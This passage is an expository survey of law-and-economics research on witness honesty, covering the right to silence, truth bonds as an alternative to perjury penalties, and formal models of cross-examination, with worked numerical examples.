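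In one of Leshem's examples, the evidence confirms an innocent suspect's story 80% of the time and a guilty suspect's story 70%. Separate evidence about the crime itself fails to incriminate the innocent suspect 90% of the time and the guilty one 80%. If jurors may hold silence against them, both suspects talk, and the jury acquits the innocent one 80% of the time and the guilty one 70%. If jurors may not convict a silent suspect without incriminating evidence, both stay silent, and the acquittal rates rise to 90% for the innocent suspect and 80% for the guilty one. The innocent suspect gains from staying silent even though the guilty one does too.

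In Leshem's model, some innocent suspects stay silent even without the right to silence if the evidence about the crime separates innocent from guilty people better than checks on their statements do. Leshem suggested that this might explain why many English suspects still refused to talk after 1994. Among those who received legal advice, the share who refused to answer any questions fell only from 20% to 13%. The model can also reproduce Seidmann and Stein's result. If the evidence about the crime does little to separate innocent from guilty people, innocent suspects talk and the right leads some guilty ones to stop lying.

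In Leshem's model, whenever the right to silence changes behavior, jurors make worse decisions by their own standard because they have to ignore useful information. Leshem therefore defends the right by arguing that innocent people may deserve more protection than the standard of proof gives them.

### Suspects who talk and jurors who notice

Roughly 80% to 90% of real suspects talk to the police, as Bibas (2003) pointed out in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty*. In one American study he cited, 12% of suspects invoked their rights, 42% incriminated themselves, and the other 46% denied guilt or made other non-incriminating statements.

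Seidmann and Stein knew that most suspects talk, and attributed this to poor judgment. They thought guilty people underestimate the risk of exposure, much as people buy too little insurance. Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, thought talking was often sensible. Only about 6% of felony defendants went to trial, so most suspects had more to gain from a good plea bargain than from a strong defense. A drug courier who confesses at once may be able to deliver the drugs under police surveillance and earn a much shorter sentence, but if she waits a week, her bosses will know about the arrest. A suspect who lies well may send the police after someone else and never have to tell his story to a jury.

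The confessions barely weaken Seidmann and Stein's argument, because a guilty person who confesses isn't copying an innocent one. The lies are a more serious problem. In the example of the dealers, the right saves nobody if more than 450 of the 800 guilty dealers lie even when silence would serve them better, because jurors are then more than 90% sure that an incriminated dealer who denies the charge is guilty. In the study Bibas cited, suspects who denied guilt or made statements that didn't incriminate them outnumbered silent ones by almost four to one. Some of them were innocent, and most of their cases would never have reached a jury, so the study doesn't show that enough guilty defendants lie to make the right useless. It does suggest that jurors would be unwise to believe a denial without supporting evidence.

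Van Kessel, in *Quieting the Guilty and Acquitting the Innocent*, objected that the theory undermines itself, because if the right to silence worked perfectly, every silent defendant would be guilty, and jurors who realized this would want to convict them all. Jurors also usually sit on one case and never learn whether their verdict was correct, so it is unclear how they would discover that fewer guilty people were lying. Van Kessel expected the right to help few innocent people, since it could help only those with an unconvincing true story and moderately strong evidence against them. And if guilty people lost the right, many would stay silent anyway, confess, or tell poor lies that helped to convict them.

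Modest distrust of jurors would be enough to make silence a bad choice. At a 50% chance of exposure, silence frees a guilty dealer 60% of the time and lying frees him 50% of the time. Lying would become the better choice if jurors convicted more than one in six of the silent dealers they should acquit. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (Lang, 2005) presents a model with a stricter condition, in which the right affects how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. The English figures are evidence against this condition, because suspects responded to the change in the law and are unlikely to have had complete confidence in juries beforehand.

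Stein (2008) defended the theory on empirical and methodological grounds in a reply with the same main title as the original article, *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*. He also argued that pooling is the only coherent and comprehensive explanation of American self-incrimination law.

The original article gave examples of this fit with the law. A suspect has no right to refuse a breath test, because a guilty driver can't lie to the device. But in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), prosecutors had ordered a man to find and hand over documents they could not describe in advance. The Supreme Court protected him because the prosecutors had relied on him to be truthful about what he had. The theory fits less well with the rule that the police may demand handwriting samples, because a guilty person can disguise his handwriting. Seidmann and Stein had to say that the courts had got that rule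 wrong. A theory can also explain why a legal rule would make sense without showing that suspects and jurors behave as it assumes.

The right to silence may not be the only way to discourage lies. In *Designing Interrogations*, Ispano and Vida (2023) modelled questioning in which the suspect has some idea of how strong the evidence is. The best procedure in their model is a back-and-forth in which the questioner discloses evidence and sometimes forgives a lie. Unlike Seidmann and Stein's argument, which depends on the jury, this procedure depends on the questioner's judgment.

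The assumption about jurors is the hardest to accept. The theory still works if many guilty people talk when they shouldn't, and Leshem showed that innocent people can benefit even if their true stories sometimes look false. But Seidmann and Stein's argument requires jurors to believe denials more readily because guilty people tend to stay silent, yet ignore that tendency when a defendant says nothing. Jurors would find this easier if many innocent people stayed silent too, as some do in Leshem's model, but a denial would then be weaker evidence of innocence.

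## The case that perjury law fails to make honesty pay

Hart's suit is a civil case, so silence would hurt Keane, and his choice on the stand is between the truth and a lie. Cross-examination may make a lie fail, and the threat of a perjury charge should deter him from telling one. But in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (2000), the law professor Cooter and the economist Emons argued that perjury's definition and penalties are badly suited to deterring lies. They proposed penalizing testimony that turns out to be wrong, even if the witness believed it.

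### A penalty that ignores the size of the lie

Cooter and Emons thought perjury was so hard to prove that prosecutors seldom try, because they must show that a witness lied knowingly and the *Bronston* rule protects literally true answers. They cited a count of 87 federal perjury cases out of nearly 50,000 criminal cases in 1997.

The penalty also depends little on what the witness gains. If only punishment deters Keane, the punishment has to cost him at least *g*/*q*, his gain divided by the chance of punishment. For a lie that gains him $50,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of punishment, that is $50 million. For a $5,000 gain and a one-in-ten chance, it is $50,000. The usual five-year maximum applies to both lies. Some penalties do grow with the gain, such as federal fines of up to twice the amount gained and orders to compensate the victim. But Cooter and Emons found nothing in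 the federal sentencing guidelines that raises a perjurer's sentence to make up for most perjurers going unpunished.

Hart can't make up the difference by suing Keane over the lie. American and British courts treat testimony as privileged, which bars civil suits over it however much damage it did. South Australia allows suits over perjury in civil cases, and Germany allows a few, including some against experts who mislead a court in competition cases. A committee of British jurists recommended in 1973 that victims of perjury be able to recover damages.

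Witnesses can reduce their risk further by sounding unsure. If Keane says that nobody mentioned a crack "as far as I recall", a prosecutor has to prove that he recalled something else. A witness whom the truth favors is instead tempted to claim certainty when he is only fairly confident, and no prosecutor is likely to charge him for it. Cooter and Emons therefore wanted sanctions that would make witnesses honest about both what they saw and how sure they were.

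### Paying for being wrong

Economists call a schedule of sanctions a truth-revealing mechanism if a witness never gains by testifying falsely under it. Cooter and Emons could name only one judge who had used such a mechanism, King Solomon, and a false mother who understood his test could have passed it. Under Cooter and Emons's own mechanism, a witness pays whenever later evidence contradicts the testimony. This is strict liability, or liability without proof of fault. Their formal version, in *Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, requires the court to find that the testimony was incorrect but not that it was dishonest.

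In one of their examples, a woman was seeing a rich old man and a poor young man when she became pregnant, and a court asks her who the father is. She gains more by naming the rich man, and whichever man she names, she gains more if she sounds certain. Suppose she thinks it was the poor man but isn't sure. Later evidence will point to the poor man with probability 2/3 and to the rich man with probability 1/3. Cooter and Emons use these numbers, in arbitrary units, for a witness in this position:

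| Testimony | Payoff | Chance of sanction | Sanction | Average sanction | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, high certainty ("definitely the rich man") | 17 | 2/3 | 33 | 22 | −5 |
| Worse, high certainty ("definitely the poor man") | 11 | 1/3 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Better, low certainty ("probably the rich man") | 7 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Worse, low certainty ("probably the poor man") | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

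The last row is the truthful answer, and no other answer leaves her better off. Two false answers tie with it, but slightly higher sanctions would break the ties.

The smallest sanctions that work include zero for the answer that gains her least. "Probably the rich man" would bring her 2 more than the truth, and evidence would contradict it two times in three, so its sanction must be 2 ÷ 2/3, or 3. "Definitely the poor man" would bring her 6 more than the truth, and evidence would contradict it one time in three, so its sanction must be 6 ÷ 1/3, or 18.

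The same sum for "definitely the rich man" gives 12 ÷ 2/3, which is also 18, but the table has 33. The sanction must be higher because the court can't see what a witness really believes, so the same sanctions have to work for everyone. Suppose a woman truly thinks it was probably the rich man. Evidence will contradict her only one time in three, so she earns 7 − 1 = 6 by telling the truth. If she claimed to be certain, she would earn 17 minus a third of the sanction, which falls to 6 only when the sanction reaches 33.

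Suppose there are two more witnesses who really are certain, and that later evidence supports such people 90% of the time. The next table shows the net payoff of every answer for all four witnesses. The truthful answers are on the diagonal, and each has a payoff at least as high as any other in its row.

| What the witness believes | Says better, high | Says worse, high | Says better, low | Says worse, low |
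|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, high | 13.7 | −5.2 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Worse, high | −12.7 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Better, low | 6 | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Worse, low | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

### Witnesses who gain by feigning doubt

The mother always gains by sounding more certain, but Keane can gain by sounding less certain. If he has to admit that the mechanic warned him, "he may have said something" will hurt him less than "yes, he told me". Cooter and Emons acknowledged that their mechanism fails for witnesses like Keane, and gave the example of an employee who has to say whether his boss attended a cartel's secret meeting. They added that the problem has a technical fix, which they set out elsewhere.

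Suppose a definite admission is worth 1 to Keane and a doubtful one 5. He is sure, so evidence would contradict either admission only 10% of the time. Feigning doubt gains him 4. To cancel that gain, the sanction for a doubtful admission that proves wrong would have to exceed the sanction for a definite one by at least 40. But a dealer with real doubts is wrong a third of the time, so admitting them would raise his average sanction by more than 13, and he would pretend to be certain.

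No sanction that applies only to wrong testimony can keep both dealers candid. A court could also charge witnesses who expressed doubt about something that proved true. With a charge of 5, Keane would do better to admit the warning, and the doubtful dealer would still do better to say he was unsure. But the court would then charge the doubtful dealer two times in three for answering honestly, which few courts would want to defend.

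### Bonds in place of fines

A judge setting these sanctions directly would have to know what each witness stood to gain and how likely the truth was to emerge. Cooter and Emons thought the two sides would know more about this, so they suggested letting the sides negotiate a truth bond. The witness puts up money and forfeits it to the other side if facts that emerge later contradict the testimony.

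In their example, a witness says "better, low certainty" and the other side suspects a lie. The trial pauses, the witness offers a bond of 2, the other side demands 4, and they settle on 3 because both expect the judge to consider that reasonable. The side requesting the bond also pays the court the bond's average payout, which is 1 if the witness is telling the truth. If this money went to the witness instead, it would compensate her for the risk of losing the bond, and she would have no more reason to be honest than before. Often nobody would need to post a bond, because a witness who expects such a demand would tell the truth.

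A bond is attractive because a liar would lose it far more often than he would be convicted of perjury. With a 60% chance of exposure and no perjury law, Keane's $50,000 lie would leave him $8,000 ahead on average. A bond of about $13,300, forfeited whenever the jury disbelieved him, would wipe out that gain. A perjury sentence that falls on one liar in a thousand would have to be as bad for him as losing $8 million to do the same.

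If juries disbelieve one honest witness in five, an honest dealer would also lose about $2,700 of his bond on average, besides losing the case. Making forfeiture depend on the verdict also changes what witnesses try to do. Borrowing an image from the economist John Maynard Keynes, Cooter and Emons compared them to judges in a beauty contest who each win a prize for picking the winner. Such judges vote for whoever they think the others will choose. A little-known expert who disagrees with a famous one might likewise say what they expected the court to believe. Witnesses would usually prefer to testify late, after hearing the rest of the evidence, and a judge might hesitate to make a finding that cost somebody a bond.

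Expert opinions raise another difficulty because they are so hard to disprove. An economist who puts a company's market share below 20% can always dispute how the market is defined. Cooter and Emons proposed that the lawyer could instead ask the economist to post a bond on the claim that at least half of industrial economists at major universities would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If the economist won't put money on half, the lawyer can ask about 30%. The expert can still argue that the majority is wrong.

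### Too large a bond, or too poor a witness

A lawyer who thinks a witness is lying will want as large a bond as possible. In the example above, the bond of 3 costs the other side 1. If the witness really believes "worse, low certainty", the evidence will contradict her two times in three, so the other side collects 2 on average, for a profit of 1.

Large bonds can lead honest witnesses to lie. Suppose a woman truthfully says that the father is probably the rich man, and his lawyer demands a bond of 9. The bond lowers her expected payoff from 7 to 4, but she would get 5 if she named the poor man, which requires no bond. If she can give only those two answers, she does better to lie when the bond is above 6, while a liar profits from falsely naming the rich man when it is below 3.

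Cooter and Emons admitted that the other side may have reason to demand too large a bond, and relied on judges to prevent it. Witnesses could be allowed to refuse a bond, with the court heavily discounting their testimony only if the request had been reasonable. Alternatively, judges could approve every bond, as they do with bail. Either way, the judge needs much of the information that bonds were meant to make unnecessary. Cooter and Emons also left a bargaining problem unsolved. Once the witness has testified, both sides can save money by agreeing to skip the payment to the court, so a witness may not believe the threat to demand a bond.

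Some witnesses couldn't raise $13,300 for a bond. Cooter and Emons imagined lenders who would judge a witness's credibility and put up the money, as bail bondsmen do for people awaiting trial. But a lender who can't tell which clients are lying will charge the honest ones for the losses the liars cause. A witness whose lender absorbs a forfeited bond risks only the fee, and a witness with no savings has little to lose even if the lender can reclaim the money. A court that discounted testimony from every witness without a bond would also end up trusting rich people more.

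The side that benefits from a lie might also offer to cover the bond. Inducing someone to commit perjury is a federal crime called subornation (Congressional Research Service, 2007). That offense requires actual perjury, though, so prosecutors would again have to prove that the witness knew the testimony was false. Cooter and Emons suggested that the law might treat paying a witness's sanction as subornation in itself.

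### Facts that never come to light

Cooter and Emons assume in their model that the later evidence turns up, without explaining how. Sanchirico cited their papers when he objected that a penalty doesn't show who deserves it. He called the mistake of assuming that it does "process begging". If the mechanic has died and the invoice is lost, Keane will keep his bond, just as he would escape a perjury charge.

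Larger sanctions can compensate if the truth emerges only occasionally, but no sanction is large enough if it never does. When evidence turns up in only one case in ten, every sanction in the example has to be ten times larger, so "definitely the rich man" would carry a penalty of 330 for a statement worth 17. An honest witness would pay no more than before on average, but a few unlucky ones would be ruined by a mistake, and many witnesses couldn't pay at all.

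Bonds may help here by giving people a reason to look for proof of a lie. Hart would collect Keane's bond, so he might keep searching for the invoice after the trial. *Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) applies this idea to news and social media, where a publisher would stake money on a story and anyone could claim the money by proving to private arbitrators that the story was false. But bonds can also help a liar who is confident that nobody will find the proof. *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) reviews research by Marshall Van Alstyne on similar guarantees, in which people trusted guaranteed claims more and could at first be misled by false ones.

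The witness who gave false testimony is often the person best able to correct it. Covey's *Recantations and the Perjury Sword* examines witnesses who admit, sometimes years after a conviction, that their testimony against the defendant was false or mistaken. Courts tend to trust the original testimony more than the retraction. Covey argues that the retraction deserves more trust, and that courts err largely because they misjudge the effect of a possible perjury charge. Strict liability would make the problem worse, because even a witness who had made an honest mistake would face punishment for correcting it.

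The mechanism doesn't make witnesses volunteer information, either. If Hart's lawyer never asks about the mechanic, Keane can leave him out and keep his bond. Bronston's answer about the company's Zurich account was true, so a bond on that statement would have been safe. Cooter and Emons said that to cover such cases, a witness would have to post a bond on the claim that he had omitted nothing relevant.

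### Witnesses with nothing to gain

Suppose a pedestrian who has nothing to gain by testifying sees two strangers' cars collide and believes the light was green. If courts charged $10,000 for any testimony that proved wrong and she had a 5% chance of being mistaken, testifying would cost her $500 on average, so she might never come forward. If someone made her testify, she could protect herself by saying she didn't get a good look at the light.

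Perjury law creates a much weaker form of the same incentive, because a court could mistake a neutral witness's error for a lie and would be more likely to do so if she had sounded certain. Cooter and Emons could find no case of a neutral witness being prosecuted for perjury. They thought existing law came close to the ideal in this respect, since their own mechanism imposes no sanction on neutral witnesses.

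Lawyers usually defend the small number of perjury cases by saying that more prosecutions would frighten witnesses away. Cooter and Emons considered this a good reason to spare neutral witnesses, but not people with a lot to gain. The mother in their example gets 5 on average from telling the truth and nothing from staying away, so she would still testify.

To exempt neutral witnesses, the court has to know who they are. The pedestrian might be a friend of one of the drivers. If the court wrongly considers her neutral, she can lie without risking a bond. If it assumes that everyone has something to gain, neutral witnesses will hedge or stay at home. Under a system of bonds, the court would therefore still need cross-examination about friendships and debts to decide who should post one.

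### Less testimony or better testimony

Sanctions that made lying unprofitable would also keep some interested witnesses from testifying. A yard hand who wants to keep his job would most like to testify that nobody warned Keane. Failing that, he would rather say nothing than tell the truth. Ordinary perjury law lets him lie at little risk, but if lying were unprofitable, he would avoid testifying if he could.

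Emons (2005), in *Perjury versus Truth Revelation*, modeled this trade-off. With truth-revealing sanctions, the defendant doesn't present witnesses with unfavorable news, so the court hears little testimony, but it is reliable. With perjury rules, the amount of testimony differs and the testimony is less informative. An earlier version, Emons (2001), *Perjury versus Truth-Revelation*, put the choice more simply, as one between more testimony and better testimony. Both versions conclude that a court seeking accuracy should choose truth-revealing sanctions, and that defendants would win equally often under either system.

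A court could learn more from fewer witnesses. Suppose 100 dealers each have a yard hand who was there when the mechanic called, and 60 of the yard hands heard no warning. If lying is safe, all 100 testify that there was no warning, and the court can be only 60% confident in each. If lying isn't worth the risk, only those 60 testify, and the other 40 dealers call no witness. The court believes the 60 and concludes that the mechanic warned the other 40 dealers.

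The court's average confidence in the dealers is 60% whether or not lying is safe. Their average chance of winning is also the same if each dealer's chance equals the court's confidence in him. But a civil court normally rules for whichever side is more likely to be right, so it would find for all 100 dealers when lying is safe and for only 60 when it isn't. Emons's result about defendants' chances needn't hold under that rule. The court also has to draw the right conclusion from a missing witness, and jurors in an American criminal trial aren't allowed to do that when the missing witness is the defendant.

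### Exaggeration that a court can correct

Sometimes the best response to false testimony is to expect it and adjust for it. In *The Optimal Amount of Falsified Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2005) asked how many interested parties a judge should hear when each will spend money to distort the evidence. The published version, *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, leaves out perjury penalties because Emons and Fluet considered them ineffective.

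Their judge has to set an amount, such as the damages that Keane owes Hart. Both men know the true figure, *x*. Hart wants a higher award and Keane a lower one. A party who claims the figure *y* pays

*γ* + ½(*y* − *x*)²

where *γ* is the fixed cost of presenting any evidence. The second term is the cost of distortion, which rises faster the further the claim moves from the truth, because documents become harder to fake and experts charge more.

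Suppose one unit is $10,000 and the true damages are $50,000. If the judge hears only Hart, each extra dollar he claims adds a dollar to the award, so he keeps exaggerating until the next dollar would cost him a dollar to support. He stops at $60,000, after spending $5,000 to support the exaggeration. The judge expects this and subtracts $10,000, so the award is correct. If Hart claimed the true $50,000 to save the $5,000, the judge would still subtract $10,000 and award him only $40,000.

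If the judge hears both men and averages their claims, an extra dollar claimed moves the award by only 50 cents, so each man exaggerates half as much. Hart claims $55,000, Keane claims $45,000, and the average is still the correct $50,000. Each spends $1,250 on distortion, so the total falls from $5,000 to $2,500. Hearing both is therefore cheaper than hearing one if the fixed cost of a second presentation is below $2,500. This weakens the economist Gordon Tullock's complaint that adversarial trials waste money because both sides pay to mislead the court. When presentations cost more than the errors they would prevent, the judge should hear neither man and award her best guess.

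Emons and Fluet also found that a judge may do better by leaving some reports unread. Suppose errors cost society $3,000 on average when the judge decides without testimony. If the judge hears both men and always reads their reports, the cost is $2,500, leaving aside fixed costs. If the judge commits to reading the reports only 60% of the time, the men exaggerate less, and errors and distortion together cost $2,100.

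Letting Keane respond to Hart may eliminate exaggeration, because Hart expects Keane to answer an inflated claim with an equally distorted one. But both could still exaggerate, and Emons and Fluet could not say for certain why the parties would settle on honesty instead.

These adjustments work only if the judge knows how much it costs each side to distort the evidence. If she hears only Hart and he can do it at half the usual cost, he will claim $70,000, and subtracting $10,000 will leave the award $10,000 too high. She also can't adjust for a flat denial this way, because an honest dealer and a lying one will both say that nobody told them about the crack, and there is no amount to subtract.

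## The case that cross-examination misleads the court

Bonds and perjury sentences work only if somebody can tell which witnesses lied, and courts mostly rely on cross-examination for that. Critics argue that a lawyer skilled enough to expose a liar can also make an honest witness look like one, and often has just as much reason to.

### Honest witnesses who look dishonest

Suppose Keane had never heard about the crack, because he really did pay the mechanic's invoice without reading the second page. Hart's lawyer asks whether the invoice reached him on March 3, whether he paid it, and whether he usually checks a bill before paying. He truthfully says yes each time, and she ends her questioning there, though his answers suggest that he knew about the crack.

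Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, criticized cross-examination after nine years as a federal trial judge in New York. He granted that lawyers' techniques expose dishonest witnesses, but he compared them to weapons "equally lethal for heroes and villains". He attributed this to the lawyer's job, which is to win without breaking the law. When two sides contradict each other about a fact, one of them must be wrong, so many lawyers can win only if the court gets the fact wrong. Frankel offered no figures and said his general claims rested on introspection, observation, reading and conversations with other judges.

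In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*, the legal historian Langbein (1985) thought American civil trials made good theatre, with their surprise witnesses and tricks of cross-examination. He saw court-led German hearings as more like routine business meetings, where a surprise witness just meant scheduling another hearing. Langbein called Wigmore's praise of cross-examination "nothing more than an article of faith". *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, Bryant's critique of Langbein, opens with that line. The comparison shows that a legal system can manage with little cross-examination, but not that German judges make fewer mistakes about witnesses.

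### What courts accept as a test

Griffin (2024), in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, argued that faith in cross-examination is itself harmful. Hostile questions can make an honest witness seem hesitant, confused or defiant, and psychological studies suggest that observers interpret these signs poorly. Questioning also often fails to expose sincere mistakes. An eyewitness who identifies the wrong man has no invented story to keep straight, and repeating the identification to police, prosecutors and a jury tends to increase the witness's confidence.

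Griffin's main complaint is that courts have mostly treated a chance to ask questions as enough to satisfy a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses. In *United States v. Owens*, a prison guard had lost part of his memory after an assault. He remembered naming his attacker from a hospital bed, but he couldn't explain the basis for the identification or say whether anyone had suggested the name to him. The Supreme Court held that the defense still had an opportunity to cross-examine him. In a Louisiana murder case, a witness had forgotten both the shooting and his police interview by the time of trial, though he could give his age and address and recognize himself on video. The trial court admitted his recorded accusation anyway, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

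Cross-examination gives courts another reason to distrust retractions. A woman who had accused Gary Dotson of rape withdrew the accusation, but the prosecutors, the judge and the governor of Illinois discounted it, partly because of her cross-examined testimony at trial. In 1989 Dotson became the first prisoner exonerated by DNA evidence.

Griffin credits cross-examination with exposing gaps in the government's case. She wants defendants to get fuller answers from it, not to have less of it. She criticizes courts for limiting questions about the deals prosecutors make with witnesses. In one cocaine case, the judge stopped the defense from asking about the 35-year sentence a cooperating witness had avoided.

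### A lawsuit in which nobody can lie

If jurors trust cross-examination too much, better instructions might help. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modeled a judge who doesn't make this mistake and knows how often honest people fail the questioning. The parties in their model can withhold evidence, much as Bronston did when he mentioned his company's Swiss account and left out his own. They can't lie outright, so the model doesn't cover a flat denial like Keane's.

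Suppose Hart's next boat floods at its mooring, and he sues the maker of its bilge pump. At first neither side knows whether the pump was defective, and the chances are even. An inspector has written a report, and such reports point to the right side 70% of the time. In half of these cases a laboratory has also tested the pump, and its test is never wrong. The case then has five stages:

1. Each side pays to search for evidence. It finds either everything that exists or nothing, and the more it spends, the better its chances.
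2. Each side chooses what to present. It may hold documents back but can't forge them. Hart loses if he presents nothing, so if he finds a favorable report and an unfavorable test, he presents only the report. If the maker has found the test too, it produces the test and wins.
3. If the judge has only Hart's favorable report, the maker's lawyer cross-examines him about whether he is holding anything back.
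4. Hart's own lawyer may then question him on redirect.
5. The judge finds for whichever side is more likely to be right, or for the maker if the chances are even.

Hart answers every question truthfully, but his answers are imperfect signs of whether he withheld a test. The judge hears the questions and knows how often honest plaintiffs, and plaintiffs who withheld a test, fail them.

### How a partisan chooses questions

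An honest plaintiff with only a favorable report is in the right 70% of the time, while one who withheld an unfavorable test is always in the wrong. If there is a 29% chance that Hart withheld a test, his chance of being in the right is 70% of the remaining 71%, or just under 50%, and he loses. The maker's lawyer can therefore win by raising the chance that Hart withheld a test to 29%, without showing that he probably did.

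In Fluet and Lanzi's first numerical example, when the procedure allows cross-examination but no redirect, the judge initially thinks there is a 17% chance that Hart withheld a test. The next table applies their formulas to four sets of questions the lawyer might ask, from most lenient to harshest.

| Honest plaintiffs who fail | Withholding plaintiffs who fail | Failures per 1,000 plaintiffs | Chance that a plaintiff who fails withheld evidence | Chance that a plaintiff who fails is in the right |
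|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 136 | 70% | 21% |
| 20% | 72% | 290 | 43% | 40% |
| 44% | 85% | 510 | 29% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 652 | 24% | 53% |

The judge would learn the most about a plaintiff who failed the lenient questions in the top row. But the maker's lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail and lose, so he chooses the questions in the third row. Even more plaintiffs would fail the harshest questions, but the judge would know that and still find for them.

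Of 1,000 plaintiffs in Hart's position, 828 have presented everything and 172 have withheld a test. The lawyer's questions trip up 364 of the honest plaintiffs and 146 of the others. A plaintiff who is tripped up therefore has about a 29% chance (146/510) of having withheld a test, and is two and a half times as likely to be honest as to have withheld one.

The judge finds against all 510. The 146 who withheld a test deserve to lose, as do 109 honest ones whose inspector's report was wrong. The other 255 deserve to win. The questioning therefore corrected 255 decisions and made another 255 wrong, so the judge would have been right just as often by ignoring it.

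This judge knows that 44% of honest plaintiffs fail, but jurors don't. If they treated failure as strong evidence of lying, the lawyer could also win with the harshest questions in the table, and cross-examination would then make verdicts worse.

In the main version of the model, the maker's lawyer questions Hart in this way even when he has found all the evidence and knows that Hart withheld nothing. A referee pointed out that this would be unethical and possibly illegal. Fluet and Lanzi also considered a lawyer who stays silent when he knows the plaintiff was honest, and they reached the same conclusions about cross-examination and redirect.

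### Why both sides search less

Accuracy falls once the parties adjust their spending. The maker searches for evidence because Hart might be hiding a laboratory test. If cross-examination defeats 85% of plaintiffs who hide such a test, the maker gains much less from finding it and so searches less. In the example, its chance of finding the evidence falls from 50% to 31%.

This also raises the judge's initial suspicion from 13% to 17%. When the maker searches hard and produces nothing, there is probably no unfavorable test to find, so its silence is weaker evidence of Hart's honesty if it searches less. The added suspicion lets the lawyer use harsher questions. Hart searches less too, because a favorable report now wins him fewer cases, and his chance of finding the evidence falls from 86% to 79%.

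The share of correct decisions falls from 76.8% to 73.7%. About 1.3 percentage points of the loss come from the maker's weaker search and 1.8 from Hart's. Fluet and Lanzi proved that, in their model, cross-examination without redirect always lowers accuracy if the questions are good enough to change decisions but not perfect. If the questions were perfect, nobody would withhold anything.

*Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes a more extreme case. A patient sues a doctor over a treatment that went wrong. Half of such patients have old medical records showing whether they had a condition that could explain the harm, and those with unfavorable records hide them. When records exist, the doctor finds them 70% of the time. Without cross-examination, the court is wrong in about 21% of cases.

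The doctor's lawyer then gets questions that every patient who hides records fails, along with 26% of the patients who have none. The court is still wrong in about 21% of cases. But the doctor no longer needs to look for records, since questioning catches everyone who hides them, so he stops looking. The court realizes this and trusts patients less. The doctor's lawyer can now win with questions that about nine in ten patients without records fail, and the court is wrong in about a third of cases.

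### What redirect repairs

The maker's lawyer counts so many failures by grouping weak signs of withholding with strong ones. An unexplained payment to a laboratory might be a strong sign, while confusion about dates might be a weak one. If the judge learns only that Hart showed one or the other, the strong sign makes the weak one look more serious than it is.

Hart's lawyer can separate them on redirect by asking the question that the maker's lawyer avoided. Among plaintiffs who fail the 44% questions in the table but would have passed the 5% ones, only 14% withheld a test, less than the 17% the judge suspected before any questioning. Once redirect shows that Hart belongs to this group, the judge finds for him.

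The maker's lawyer expects this, so he gives up the weak signs in advance. In the example, the false-positive rate falls from 44% to 5% and the true-positive rate from 85% to 55%. Redirect therefore helps some deceitful plaintiffs as well as many honest ones. The maker also goes back to searching harder, which lowers the judge's initial suspicion to 15%.

Of 1,000 plaintiffs in Hart's position, 850 are now honest and 150 have withheld a test. Of those 150, 82 fail the questioning, as do 41 honest plaintiffs, so about 67% of the plaintiffs who fail (82 of 123) have withheld a test. The judge rightly finds against 94 plaintiffs and wrongly against 29.

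Fluet and Lanzi's second example keeps the same evidence and search costs but changes what questioning can prove. In the first example, some answers nearly prove withholding, but no answer more than moderately supports a plaintiff's honesty. The second example has answers that nearly prove honesty but none that strongly indicate withholding. The two kinds of questioning are equally good by a common measure. If one honest and one withholding plaintiff were questioned, the withholding one would look more suspicious 83% of the time with either kind.

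| | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examination | 86% | 50% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Withholding easier to prove, cross-examination alone | 79% | 31% | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Withholding easier to prove, redirect added | 84% | 41% | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |
| Honesty easier to prove, cross-examination alone | 76% | 13% | 65% | 99% | 71.7% |
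| Honesty easier to prove, redirect added | 83% | 38% | 19% | 65% | 76.0% |

When honesty is easier to prove, the maker's lawyer can cast suspicion on anyone who fails to prove it, and 65% of honest plaintiffs fail. Redirect recovers most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stays below the 76.8% that the judge would achieve with no questioning. The judge learns slightly more from a plaintiff who has evidence, but fewer plaintiffs find any, and those who find none always lose.

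Even a judge who saw all the evidence would be right only 85% of the time, because some cases have no laboratory test. Fluet and Lanzi chose these inputs for illustration, so the percentages aren't estimates for real courts. Cross-examination alone makes the court less accurate than no examination, and this is a general result of the model. Whether adding redirect makes the court more accurate than no examination depends on the inputs.

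### Questions from the judge

A judge who could ask Hart the same questions herself would get the same result as cross-examination followed by redirect. To decide correctly as often as possible, she would count a sign against Hart only if that sign alone made the maker at least as likely as Hart to be right. With redirect in the first example, such a sign has to be about 2.3 times as common among withholding plaintiffs as among honest ones. The maker's lawyer ends up counting the same signs, because Hart's lawyer can isolate any weaker one. Without redirect, the signs the maker's lawyer counts need to be only about 1.9 times as common on average, so he can include many that mean nothing on their own.

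This supports court-led procedure as a substitute for redirect, but only if the judge knows what to ask. In the model, unless the maker's lawyer has found the evidence himself, he knows no more than the judge about what Hart may be hiding. But in the suit against Keane, Hart's lawyer may have toll records and phone bills that the judge has never seen.

Frankel disliked partisan questioning but was also wary of American judges taking over the questioning. An American judge comes to the case without an investigator's file and, according to Frankel, sees it from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". She may expose one side's secrets without suspecting the other's, and jurors may treat her questions as hints about the verdict. Frankel questioned witnesses actively at first but came to prefer suggesting questions to the lawyers. Another federal judge, Charles Wyzanski, became more active over the same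 period, so experience on the bench doesn't settle how much judges should question witnesses themselves.

In the United States, supporters of cross-examination in campus sexual-assault hearings wanted to protect accused students' right to a fair process, while opponents feared that it would stop victims from reporting assaults. The dispute produced a proposed compromise in which the accused student would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask those most likely to clarify the case. This would draw on the parties' knowledge of the case but give them less control over the questioning.

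### What defenders can reply

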